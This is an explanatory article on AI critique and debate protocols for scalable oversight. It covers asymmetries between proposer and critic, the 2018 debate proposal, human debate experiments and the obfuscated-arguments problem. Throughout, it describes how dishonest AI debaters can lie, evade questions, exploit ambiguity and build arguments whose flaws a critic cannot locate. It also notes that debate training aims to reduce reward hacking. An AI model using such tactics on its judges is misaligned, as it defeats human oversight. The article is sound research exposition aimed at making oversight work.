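# Asymmetries between attack and defence in AI critique and debate protocols

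## What critique and debate protocols are, and how attack and defence can be unequal

Critique and debate protocols are procedures for deciding whether to trust an AI system's answer. One system, the proposer, gives an answer and defends it. Another, the critic, reports flaws in the answer. A judge, either a person or a model, then decides whether the answer stands. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the best-known version. Later authors also call the proposer the generator, prover, consultant or Alice, and the critic the responder, estimator or Bob.

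Critique and debate protocols belong to a field called scalable oversight. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) defines the field as the search for training methods that use AI's growing abilities to let humans give accurate feedback to systems more capable than themselves.

The underlying difficulty is that someone has to accept or reject an answer they cannot check unaided. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts long legal contracts. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so every passage has to be right, but it would be too expensive to have experts read in full every draft the model produces in training.

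Mathematicians met the same difficulty in October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model. They relate to 372 open problems, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), and even experts cannot follow some of them. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reported that only 300 of the results are in a form that a computer can verify, and that people could take years to check the whole release. Good writing used to be some evidence of good mathematics, but Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* that AI "has broken that signal", since its answers look convincing whether they are right or wrong.

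Some answers serve as their own proof. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) recalls the standard example of deciding whether any choice of true and false for the variables in a long logical formula makes the whole formula true. Finding such a choice can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values. A contract or a large piece of software has no proof of that kind, so a critic is added in the hope that it will at least show the judge where to look.

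In research on these protocols, the judge is usually the weaker party by design. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, called "sandwiching". A non-expert works with a capable AI system that may not share the non-expert's intentions, and the experimenters measure both against a reference supplied by an expert. Many experimenters replace the non-expert with a small language model and the expert with an answer key, which is cheaper and quicker. The small model stands in for a future human who faces a system smarter than any human.

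### One question, four set-ups

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that applies to all the set-ups. An AI system has written a large pull request (a package of proposed changes to a program), and somebody must decide whether the new code is correct.

A judge working alone reads the code and decides. Papers often use a slightly different baseline, called direct question answering, in which the judge solves the task without seeing anyone else's answer.

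In a consultancy, the proposer also argues for its code, but with no opponent. In some versions it answers the judge's questions too. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in the position of a consultancy judge. Consultancies come in two forms, and the choice of form affects how to interpret any comparison with debate. In the assigned form, the experimenters make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. This simulates a bad case and makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat, so Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, use the open form, in which the consultant argues for whatever answer it chose.

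A single critique adds one turn, in which the critic reads the pull request and claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The judge then has a narrow claim to check, but if the claim is wrong, the proposer has no turn in which to rebut it.

In a debate with rebuttal, the proposer answers by tracing the function through that input, line by line, and arrives at the right value. The critic disputes one line of the trace, a call to a library function, and claims that the library behaves differently. The proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one on the production machines. The judge can now settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the pull request.

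In a symmetric debate, two systems defend rival answers and attack each other's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead recommend unequal roles, a proposer and a critic, especially for open-ended tasks, where one side has to put forward a solution before the other can dispute it. When the roles differ, the rules can favour one of them in at least six ways.

### Six ways in which the sides can differ

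Burden is what each side has to show, and which side has the heavier burden depends on the form of the claim. If the proposer offers a fifty-line proof, every line must be sound, so the critic needs to find only one flaw. The critic also has the lighter burden when the proposer claims that a formula has no solution, because producing one solution refutes the claim. But if the proposer claims that a solution exists, it need only produce one, while a critic who denies it must rule out every candidate.

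Computation is the amount of work each side must do or can do. A proposer might take a minute to write a thousand-step argument containing an error that would take a critic years to find. In their 2023 model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues deliberately put the honest side at a disadvantage. It is limited to a feasible amount of computation, meaning an amount that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, while the dishonest side can compute without limit. A protocol that still favours the honest side under these conditions does not depend on the two sides having equal computation.

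Attack and defence can be unequal in information, meaning what each side can see. The system that wrote a piece of code may have private reasoning that records which cases it never tested, while the critic has only the finished code. Debaters usually also have information that the judge lacks, and experimenters often create this gap on purpose, for instance by showing an article to the debaters but not to the judge. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". It is a convenient but incomplete substitute, because a judge who cannot follow the reasoning needs a different kind of help from one who only lacks a document and can be shown a quotation.

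Turn order is the order in which the two sides speak, and what matters most is who speaks last. If the critic does, it can make a false objection that the other side has no chance to answer. Designers can let both sides speak at once, as Elasky and colleagues do in their rounds of argument, or run the debate twice with the order reversed. Neither remedy removes the order completely when there is a proposer, because the critic cannot object until the proposer has given an answer.

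Each side's reward is what it gains from the verdict, and in the usual design these gains are exactly opposed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposer a reward *r*, the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic 1 − *r*. The critic therefore earns nothing when the judge unanimously accepts a right answer, and earns as much for persuading the judge to reject a right answer as for exposing a wrong one. Other designs let the critic agree with the proposer, so that it can win by endorsing good work.

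The last difference is between the two mistakes a judge can make. It can reject a right answer, which is a false alarm, or accept a wrong one, which is a missed error. These are rarely equally harmful. A second inspection of a sound brake controller wastes a day, while approving a faulty one can kill somebody. Theorists therefore set a separate limit on each mistake. In the 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, "completeness" *c* is the lowest probability with which the judge accepts a right answer, whatever a dishonest critic does, and "soundness" *s* is the highest probability with which it accepts a wrong one, whatever a dishonest proposer does. The false-alarm rate is then at most 1 − *c*, and the missed-error rate is at most *s*.

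Elasky and colleagues argue that when verdicts serve as training rewards, missed errors are worse than false alarms, because they teach the model that flawed reasoning earns rewards, whereas a false alarm only withholds a reward the model deserved. A wrong verdict of either kind can also lead to more than one further mistake. Lechner and colleagues prove that for any constant *d* above 1, there are learning problems in which the debaters need make no more than *d* mistakes with a faultless judge, but *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, *k* wrong labels need cause little more than *k* mistakes in the long run.

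### Ten steps and a fairly good critic

When a proposer must get every step of an answer right, even a low error rate per step can make many answers wrong. Suppose an answer has ten steps, each with an independent 98% chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is 0.98^10, or about 0.82, so nearly one answer in five contains an error.

Now add a critic that finds the flaw in 80% of the wrong answers and objects to 20% of the right ones. Over 10,000 answers the expected numbers are these:

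| | Critic objects | Critic does not object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 1,634 (false alarms) | 6,537 | 8,171 |
| Answer is wrong | 1,463 | 366 (missed errors) | 1,829 |
| Total | 3,097 | 6,903 | 10,000 |

Of the 3,097 objections, 1,463 (about 47%) are justified. The critic judges four out of five right answers and four out of five wrong answers correctly, but more than half of its objections are unjustified because right answers far outnumber wrong ones.

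A judge who always obeyed this critic would reach the correct verdict on 8,000 answers, while one who ignored it and accepted everything would be correct on 8,171. But this count treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Obeying the critic catches 1,463 errors that the judge would otherwise miss and adds 1,634 false alarms, so it is the better policy if a missed error is more than about 1.12 times as bad as a false alarm. The objections are also informative. An answer that draws one has a 47% chance of being wrong, compared with 18% for an answer picked at random and about 5% for one that draws none. A judge who can check the single disputed step can also reach a verdict without simply obeying the critic.

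So attacking correctly is harder than just attacking. A critic that objected to every answer without reading any would catch every error, but only 18% of its objections would be to answers that were wrong. A count of the errors caught is therefore little evidence of a critic's skill by itself. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI overseers, using two terms from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well the overseer tells flawed work from sound work, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem it requires before it rejects the work. An overseer that rejects more work may have higher sensitivity, or it may only have a lower criterion.

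The usual measure of sensitivity for the critic above is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of wrong answers it catches, *F* is the share of right answers it objects to, and *z* converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. With *H* at 80% and *F* at 20%, *d′* is about 1.68. If the critic becomes more reluctant to object, by half a unit on the same scale, while *d′* stays fixed, it catches 63% of the wrong answers and objects to 9% of the right ones. About 61% of its objections are then justified, up from 47%, and false alarms fall from 1,634 to roughly 730, but missed errors rise from 366 to about 670. The critic is no better at telling right from wrong, so whether the change is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

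The share of justified objections also depends on how reliable the proposer is. If each step were 99.8% reliable, the whole answer would be right 98% of the time, and the same critic would be justified in only about 7% of its objections. A critic useful against today's proposer will mostly raise false alarms against a much better one, unless its false-alarm rate also falls.

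## The 2018 debate proposal and its claim about lying and refuting

A critic can be wrong too, so someone has to check its objections, and then the replies to them. Irving and colleagues built their 2018 proposal around this regress. A person can easily supervise some tasks by demonstrating them. Other tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, are too hard to demonstrate, but a person can recognise success. On even harder tasks, a person would miss the flaws in an answer unless someone pointed them out, and might then be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw was real. Irving and colleagues propose letting two AI systems argue back and forth until they reach a statement simple enough for the person to judge.

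### The rules and the central claim

The basic game has two agents, Alice and Bob, and a human judge:

1. Both agents see the question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
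5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The debates are mainly for training the agents, and a trained agent can give its answer without a debate. The rules also let each agent choose which answer to defend, so neither has to lie. Both can give the true answer and compete over who supports it better.

Whether debate works depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it is, they hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. They also hope that training by self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself, will come close to that equilibrium, and that the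 resulting agents will be about as capable as agents trained without any safety measures.

These hopes could fail even if the central claim is true. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One agent then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

The claim also has to hold for lies by either side, since the critic may have to refute a false answer and the proposer may have to refute a false objection to a right answer. A judge might be good at seeing through false answers but poor at seeing through false objections, in which case the claim would hold when the proposer lies but not when the critic does.

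### How one line of argument stands in for a whole tree

The paper's example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent resigns because it believes nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind.

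The full case for either destination is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies, too large to show anyone. A debate follows a single path through it. If both agents are strong and choose their best move at every turn, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, in which a beginner cannot evaluate a professional's opening move but can see who has the higher score at the end.

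For the path to serve this purpose, an agent must not change its argument halfway. If Alice answered the case for Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would be conceding that Bali beats Alaska, and she should lose. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they have in mind fully trained agents that already use the best arguments available.

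A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points, however many the opponent has made. In competitive debating, by contrast, debaters lose credit for leaving a point unanswered. Irving and colleagues expect that human judges may find their rule counterintuitive. If Bob makes one moving argument and one weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. The rule is also hard to apply to arguments that combine several weak pieces of evidence into a strong case. For these, the paper suggests that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

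### What the comparison with PSPACE shows

Irving and colleagues support the idea of a single path with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory problems require. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm that makes no mistakes, and they give the agents unlimited computing power. Working alone, this judge can decide the problems in the class P. If one agent supplies an answer for the judge to check, the judge can decide the problems in NP. Adding an opponent's reply allows questions of the form "is there an *x* such that, for every *y*, the judge accepts?", and each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the debate can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

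One example is counting the prime numbers below 2^100. Nobody could check them all, but Alice can state the total for the whole range and for its lower half, which together determine the total for the upper half. If her overall total is false, her total for at least one half must be false. Bob points out a false half, Alice splits it again, and after about a hundred rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to test whether that number is prime.

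*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location of that gate, its stated output and its two inputs. For a circuit of *s* gates this takes at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, so a circuit of about a million gates needs at most 23. The paper proves that, for any problem an efficient debate can solve, the judge can reach a decision by reading a number of bits that grows only logarithmically with the size of the question.

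These theorems show that a judge's limited time need not restrict what a debate can settle. They are much less informative about real debaters, because they assume debaters with unlimited computing power, as does the 2026 paper. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. A debater with unlimited computing power always knows this, but a real critic may not. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only", and they note that their model judge is limited but never wrong, whereas people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

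The prime-counting method also fails for some questions that involve chance. Suppose Alice has to report a typical outcome of a simulation that includes random noise. She can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Bob then cannot point to a false step, even though her answer is misleading. Irving and colleagues left open what a natural debate about such a simulation would look like.

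Seven years later, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), listed several things debate still needed: guarantees about how thoroughly training explores possible behaviour, good human input, and a solution to obfuscated arguments.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

The 2018 paper's only formal experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Two debaters see the whole image, while the judge sees only the pixels they reveal. One debater argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing one pixel each, up to a total of four or six, and each must be nonzero, meaning part of the written stroke. The debaters can mislead the judge by choosing which pixels to reveal, but they cannot misreport a pixel.

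The judge is a small neural network that Irving and colleagues trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random nonzero pixels. The debaters choose each move by search rather than with a trained network, trying 10,000 continuations and using the judge to evaluate how each would end. The experiment therefore comes close to showing what ideal players could do.

In the main version, the liar commits to a particular wrong digit before the first pixel, and the judge compares only the two claimed digits. In the other version the liar makes no commitment and wins if the judge's best guess is any wrong digit. The figures for debate show how often the honest debater won:

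| | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy on random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| No commitment, honest debater moves first | 51.0% | 67.4% |
| No commitment, liar moves first | 68.4% | 81.5% |
| Commitment, honest debater moves first | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| Commitment, liar moves first | 86.7% | 90.4% |

Commitment helped the honest debater: averaged over both turn orders, debate with commitment raised accuracy to 85.2% with four pixels and 88.9% with six, compared with 59.7% and 74.4% without it. Commitment also removed most of the effect of turn order. Moving second is an advantage for either side. For the honest debater, it was worth 17 percentage points with four pixels and 14 with six when the liar had not committed, but only about 3 points when the liar had.

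Commitment helps because the honest debater then knows which claim to refute. If the liar has claimed a 9, the honest debater can reveal the pixels that best separate the true digit from a 9. Without commitment, the honest debater has to guard against nine wrong digits with the same few pixels. The experimenters played a separate game for each wrong digit and counted the image as a win for the liar if the liar won any of them, so the liar was not held back by a poor choice of lie.

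The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this was probably because debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. A debater could not show that a 5 is not an 8 by revealing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink, so this small restriction made some false claims much harder to refute than others.

The experiment gives good reason to think that choosing evidence adversarially can work better than choosing it at random, but it involves no language, and the debaters cannot lie about the evidence itself. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each debater could reveal one pixel. They report that lying was extremely difficult once players knew the game, but the trials were informal.

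### Variants meant to make the contest more equal

Section 6 of the 2018 paper suggests several ways to reduce asymmetry. Debate needs agents of similar strength, because a much stronger agent could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. Giving both agents the same network weights solves this. The asymmetry from turn order is harder to remove. Having the agents speak simultaneously may make the game noisier and harder to learn, and running a second debate in reverse order doubles the judge's reading. The judge could instead give one side a fixed bonus, as Go does for the player who moves second, but this requires graded scores, and it is unclear how to ask people for them.

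Choosing the speaking order at random gives both debaters an equal chance, but the verdict may still be arbitrary. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a mathematical model based on the digit game, in which debaters take turns revealing true facts and the judge updates its beliefs after each one. Suppose the question is whether an odd or an even number of switches is on, and the judge expects most switches to be off. Each time a debater reveals a switch that is on, the judge confidently changes its answer, so whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the order changes the result a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth.

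In another variant, each agent could see the other's internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it works. Irving and colleagues expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute before the judge. A different agent could also make each statement, so that no agent has a motive to defend an earlier agent's mistake. The judge would then have to evaluate individual statements mid-debate, which can be much harder than deciding who won overall. The judge could also award a score between −1 and 1 instead of a win or loss. When only winning counts, an agent that is behind has reason to gamble on a misleading argument. A graded score penalises gambles that lower the agent's expected score.

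### Must a defender win on every condition?

None of these variants changes what each side has to show. *The limits of AI safety via debate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this burden can be badly unequal. If you travelled back to 1800 and told someone that you played the video game Fortnite today, your side would have to show both that such a game is possible and that you played it, while your opponent would only have to refute one of them.

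Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the attacker gets only one try. It must choose the condition it thinks is weakest. If it concedes that point and turns to another condition, the judge should give the win to the defender. The debate about Fortnite might narrow to electricity, and then to whether two balloons rubbed on hair repel each other slightly, which a person in 1800 could test. The judge never hears the case for the conditions the attacker left alone, but the attacker's choice suggests that the judge would have found them more convincing.

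Limiting the attacker to one challenge can greatly improve the defender's chances. Suppose a true claim rests on three conditions, and the defender has an 80% chance of defending each one, independently of the others. If the attacker may challenge all three, the defender wins 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of debates. If the attacker must choose one, the defender wins 80%. With ten such conditions, the figures would be about 11% and 80%. The benefit is smaller when one condition is much weaker than the rest. If the defender's chances on three conditions are 95%, 90% and 60%, the defender still wins about 51% of debates when the attacker may challenge all three, but only 60% when the attacker picks the weakest.

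The same rule protects false claims. Suppose one of the three conditions is false, and the defender survives an attack on it only 20% of the time, while the other two are as defensible as before. The judge would then reject claims at these rates:

| | Attacker may challenge all three | Attacker chooses one and knows which is weakest | Attacker chooses one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claim (false alarm) | 49% | 20% | 20% |
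| False claim (error caught) | 87% | 80% | 40% |

The rule removes more than half of the false alarms and lets through only a few more errors when the attacker knows where the claim is weakest, but most false claims survive when the attacker has to guess. Shah's reply assumes that the attacker is as capable as the defender, but even an equally capable attacker may be unable to find the weak point. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments.

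The rule does no harm when both players are perfect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show this in their 2026 paper with a second game, in which a defender claims that a logic circuit outputs 0. An OR gate outputs 0 only if both of its inputs are 0, so the challenger chooses which input to dispute. An AND gate outputs 0 if either input is 0, so the defender chooses which input to rely on. The players work down through the circuit this way until they reach one bit of the original input, which the judge looks up. The defender never has to justify both inputs of a gate, and a perfect challenger always disputes a false claim if there is one.

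The rule also relies on debaters being able to make broad claims. In Kovařík and Carey's model, debaters can only reveal individual facts, so the LessWrong objection is correct there. Suppose a statement is true only if ten conditions all hold, and the judge initially gives each an even chance. An honest debater with seven turns can establish seven of them, so the judge ends up giving the statement a one-in-eight chance of being true. The opponent wins by not revealing the other three. If the honest debater could instead assert that all ten conditions hold, and the opponent had to name one that fails, a single check would settle the matter. Kovařík and Carey therefore regard high-level claims, and the commitments they create, as critical to the success of debate.

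Human judges would have to enforce the rule, which is easier if the attacker's opening claim is precise. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says that Lemma 23.8 contains the *first* mistake. This commits her to accepting everything before the lemma, so she cannot reject one earlier statement after another when Bob cites them in his defence.

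Shah's reply persuaded the post's author on this point, but they also discussed a harder case, in which current physics is fundamentally wrong and both debaters know it. The honest debater has to introduce an unfamiliar theory, while the dishonest one can appeal to what the judge already believes. Shah agreed that a short debate would reward deception here. The author later became more optimistic, because the honest debater can point out inconsistencies in the accepted theory before explaining the new one. The training runs by Kenton and colleagues give some support to the idea that attacking is easier than establishing an alternative. Getting a judge to adopt the true solution appeared considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes, but also harder than exploiting the judge's blind spots.

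### Objections that only look like flaws

An attacker may also win with an objection that is wrong. *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, a post about the rewards in debate, first considers a single critique, where the critic is rewarded for pointing out anything that looks like a flaw to the judge. This helps people catch flaws they would not notice themselves but can confirm once they see them. However, some features of a good answer only look like flaws, which gives the critic too large an advantage. To correct this, the post suggests letting the proposer respond, and the critic respond in turn.

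A right of reply lets the proposer explain why the apparent flaw is harmless, but the explanation takes time. On some questions in Kovařík and Carey's model, a dishonest debater can reveal a fact that seems to refute the true answer until the honest debater reveals a second fact that cancels it. The honest debater needs at least one turn to answer each such objection, and several turns to answer some of them. If the dishonest debater can keep producing them, the judge runs out of patience before the honest debater has made their own case. Shah's rule against switching arguments would limit the attacker to one of these objections, though a single objection that needs a long answer could still be enough in a short debate. Experiments with weaker judges have since measured how much a rebuttal helps in practice.

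*AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* warns against penalising both sides whenever the judge ends up unsure, which designers might do to discourage confusing objections. Suppose a critic notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain, and pointing it out would raise the critic's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. The critic gains by speaking up if confusion counts as a draw, but does better to keep quiet if confusion means that both sides lose, in which case the judge never hears about the flaw.

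## Arguments whose flaw the critic cannot find

Sometimes a critic is sure that an argument is wrong but cannot find the mistake. Researchers at OpenAI met this problem in late 2019 while testing debate with people in place of AI systems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes those debates and the rules the team invented to stop dishonest debaters from evading refutation.

### The human debates of 2019

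Two people who understood a question well played the AI systems. One honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a clearly worse one. A judge who knew less had to work out which answer was right. The team chose questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little mathematics. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team had also tried hiding a text from the judge, but preferred physics because the judge had to deal with unfamiliar and confusing concepts.

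At first the debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to compare the verdicts of online crowdworkers with verdicts reached without a debate. But the crowdworkers rushed, and the debates were still unreliable with better judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The team therefore stopped looking for a statistical improvement over a baseline and instead aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes. The team mostly debated in-house and rewrote the rules whenever somebody found a way to cheat, so it learned a lot about how dishonest debaters escape but much less about how often they do.

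The simplest tactic was evasion. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if an iceberg's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a new question in return. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered, and in many debates both debaters ended up repeating their strongest points.

A dishonest debater could also control how the judge thought about the problem by breaking it down in a misleading way and then making only true claims within that framework. The honest debater then had to spend the debate attacking the framework. Barnes and colleagues found that this seemed to go worse than when the honest debater built a case, contrary to the 2018 proposal's hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

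The team responded with stricter rules that treated both sides alike:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, made up of two to four claims and at most 250 characters long.
2. Both then object to parts of the other's argument.
3. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one.
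5. Whoever wins the last round wins the whole debate.

These rules made evasion harder, but they exposed a problem with ambiguity. In one debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so water spills over the side of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If it includes the air, an increase would make the water spill, but the displacement does not increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the claim under attack, and the honest debater struggled to explain the switch in 250 characters.

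The team addressed this with cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent, frozen at the moment when the opponent made a particular statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument later came under attack, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. The honest debater asks whether "the iceberg" includes the air. If the copy answers consistently, the honest debater attacks whichever claim is false on that reading. If the answers vary, the debater shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up little of the judge's time.

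Cross-examination puts questions to a copy of a debater. AI systems are easy to copy, but human debaters needed a substitute. In one version, the debaters replay the debate from the disputed statement whenever an answer surprises the questioner. In another, which Barnes and colleagues had not tried, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement answers the same question. In the complexity model, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues thought that it helped in practice, but they suspected that the game had no equilibrium, because it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to one copy of itself while coordinating with another.

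By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had added a rule for uncertain claims. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. A judge who rewards the answer closer to the outcome will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. They therefore scored the stated probabilities so that a debater does best on average by reporting its real degree of belief. None of these changes helped when the honest debater could not find the flaw.

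### When both sides know there is a mistake but not where

Elizabeth Barnes first encountered an argument whose flaw she could not find while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She reasoned that without friction both jets must travel equally far, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. But the dishonest side could appeal to Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, and argue that one jet would travel farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she could not say which step failed. Under the rules, an argument counted as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it.

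Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem. The argument is long, a few flawed steps make it invalid, and neither debater knows which steps are flawed. Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller primes, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater denies that it has any prime factors by picking a number *X* and claiming that there are none below *X* and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably say which one could also factor the number.

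They also give a method that needs no cryptography. To defend a false claim *F*, the dishonest debater picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false. The debater then claims that *A* is true, and that if *A* is true then *F* is true. Exactly one of these claims is false. If *A* is false, the first claim is false. If *A* is true, the second is false, since *F* is false. The debater then splits each claim in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, only one of which is false. To find it, the critic has to settle seven uncertain statements in a row.

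As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying. Such arguments might be unusually easy to build in physics. Other experts might also be better at finding the flaws, which Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested.

### Why the critic cannot simply say "there is a mistake somewhere"

Suppose a proposer's argument has 100 sub-claims, all of which must hold, and both sides know that exactly one is false. A critic who must name the false one will succeed 1% of the time. If the critic can state probabilities instead, it can say that each sub-claim is 99% likely to be true. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The critic still can't locate the flaw, but the judge now has a reason to doubt the conclusion.

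A dishonest critic can do the same to an honest proposer. If all 100 sub-claims are true but a critic gives each a 1% chance of being wrong, the judge gets the same figure of 37%. Letting critics win on general doubt therefore penalises honest arguments for being long, but requiring them to name the flaw lets obfuscated arguments through. Barnes and Christiano point out that the judge sees almost the same thing in both cases: a complicated argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says it probably contains a mistake. If the judge checks a random step, it will almost certainly be correct either way.

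Long honest arguments are common. Barnes and Christiano wrote one out and reached around 30 claims with less than half the argument expanded. The largest disagreement among the lowest-level claims was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to ask for that much confidence.

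Commenters on their post suggested that the honest debater could start a separate debate about whether the opponent's argument looks obfuscated. This might work for RSA-2048, where the honest debater may persuade the judge that a proof about a primality test is much easier to check than a claim about factors. But an expert's suspicion often comes from solving many similar problems, and the expert may not be able to justify it in steps a layperson could follow.

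Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw in a false one. The argument must either be short enough to search or robust enough that only many flaws together could overturn its conclusion. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by either kind of argument. Later theorists have mostly accepted this restriction and tried to work within it.

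### Writing out the whole argument

The most direct remedy is to make the proposer write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues do in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate. The critic disputes a step, and the judge checks it. If the step is sound, the proposer wins; otherwise, the critic does. An obfuscated argument fails because a critic who can do about as much work as the proposer can check every step.

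"Doubly-efficient" means that the honest side needs little more computation to win the debate than to solve the problem, and that the number of human judgements stays fixed however hard the problem is. A person checking a contract would look at the same small number of sentences whether it had ten pages or a thousand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the result to human judgements that vary at random, and they have verified the main theorem for that case in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The paper contains no experiments with language models.

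The theorem assumes that the full argument is short enough to write out. If each claim breaks into ten others, and this continues for six levels, there are a million claims at the bottom. The judge might look at only one of them, but the proposer has to produce them all. For the pull request described earlier, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later called this "a significant sacrifice", because the original appeal of debate was that nobody had to write out the whole tree. Barnes and Christiano had already noted in 2020 that, with enough computing power to check every step, both debaters could write out their entire proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for flaws.

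### Making the proposer find the critic's mistake

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, allows arguments too long to write out. It does this by giving the two sides different jobs. The proposer (the "prover") breaks claims down and chooses which part to examine. The critic (the "estimator") only states probabilities. A debate goes like this:

1. The proposer answers a yes-or-no question, and the critic states the probability that the true answer is yes.
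2. The proposer says whether the critic's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. The critic gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from the critic's earlier figure in the direction the proposer predicted, the proposer gains the difference on average and the critic loses it. If it differs in the other direction, the critic gains.
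5. The proposer chooses one sub-claim to break down next. In the final round, human judgement replaces the critic's new probabilities.

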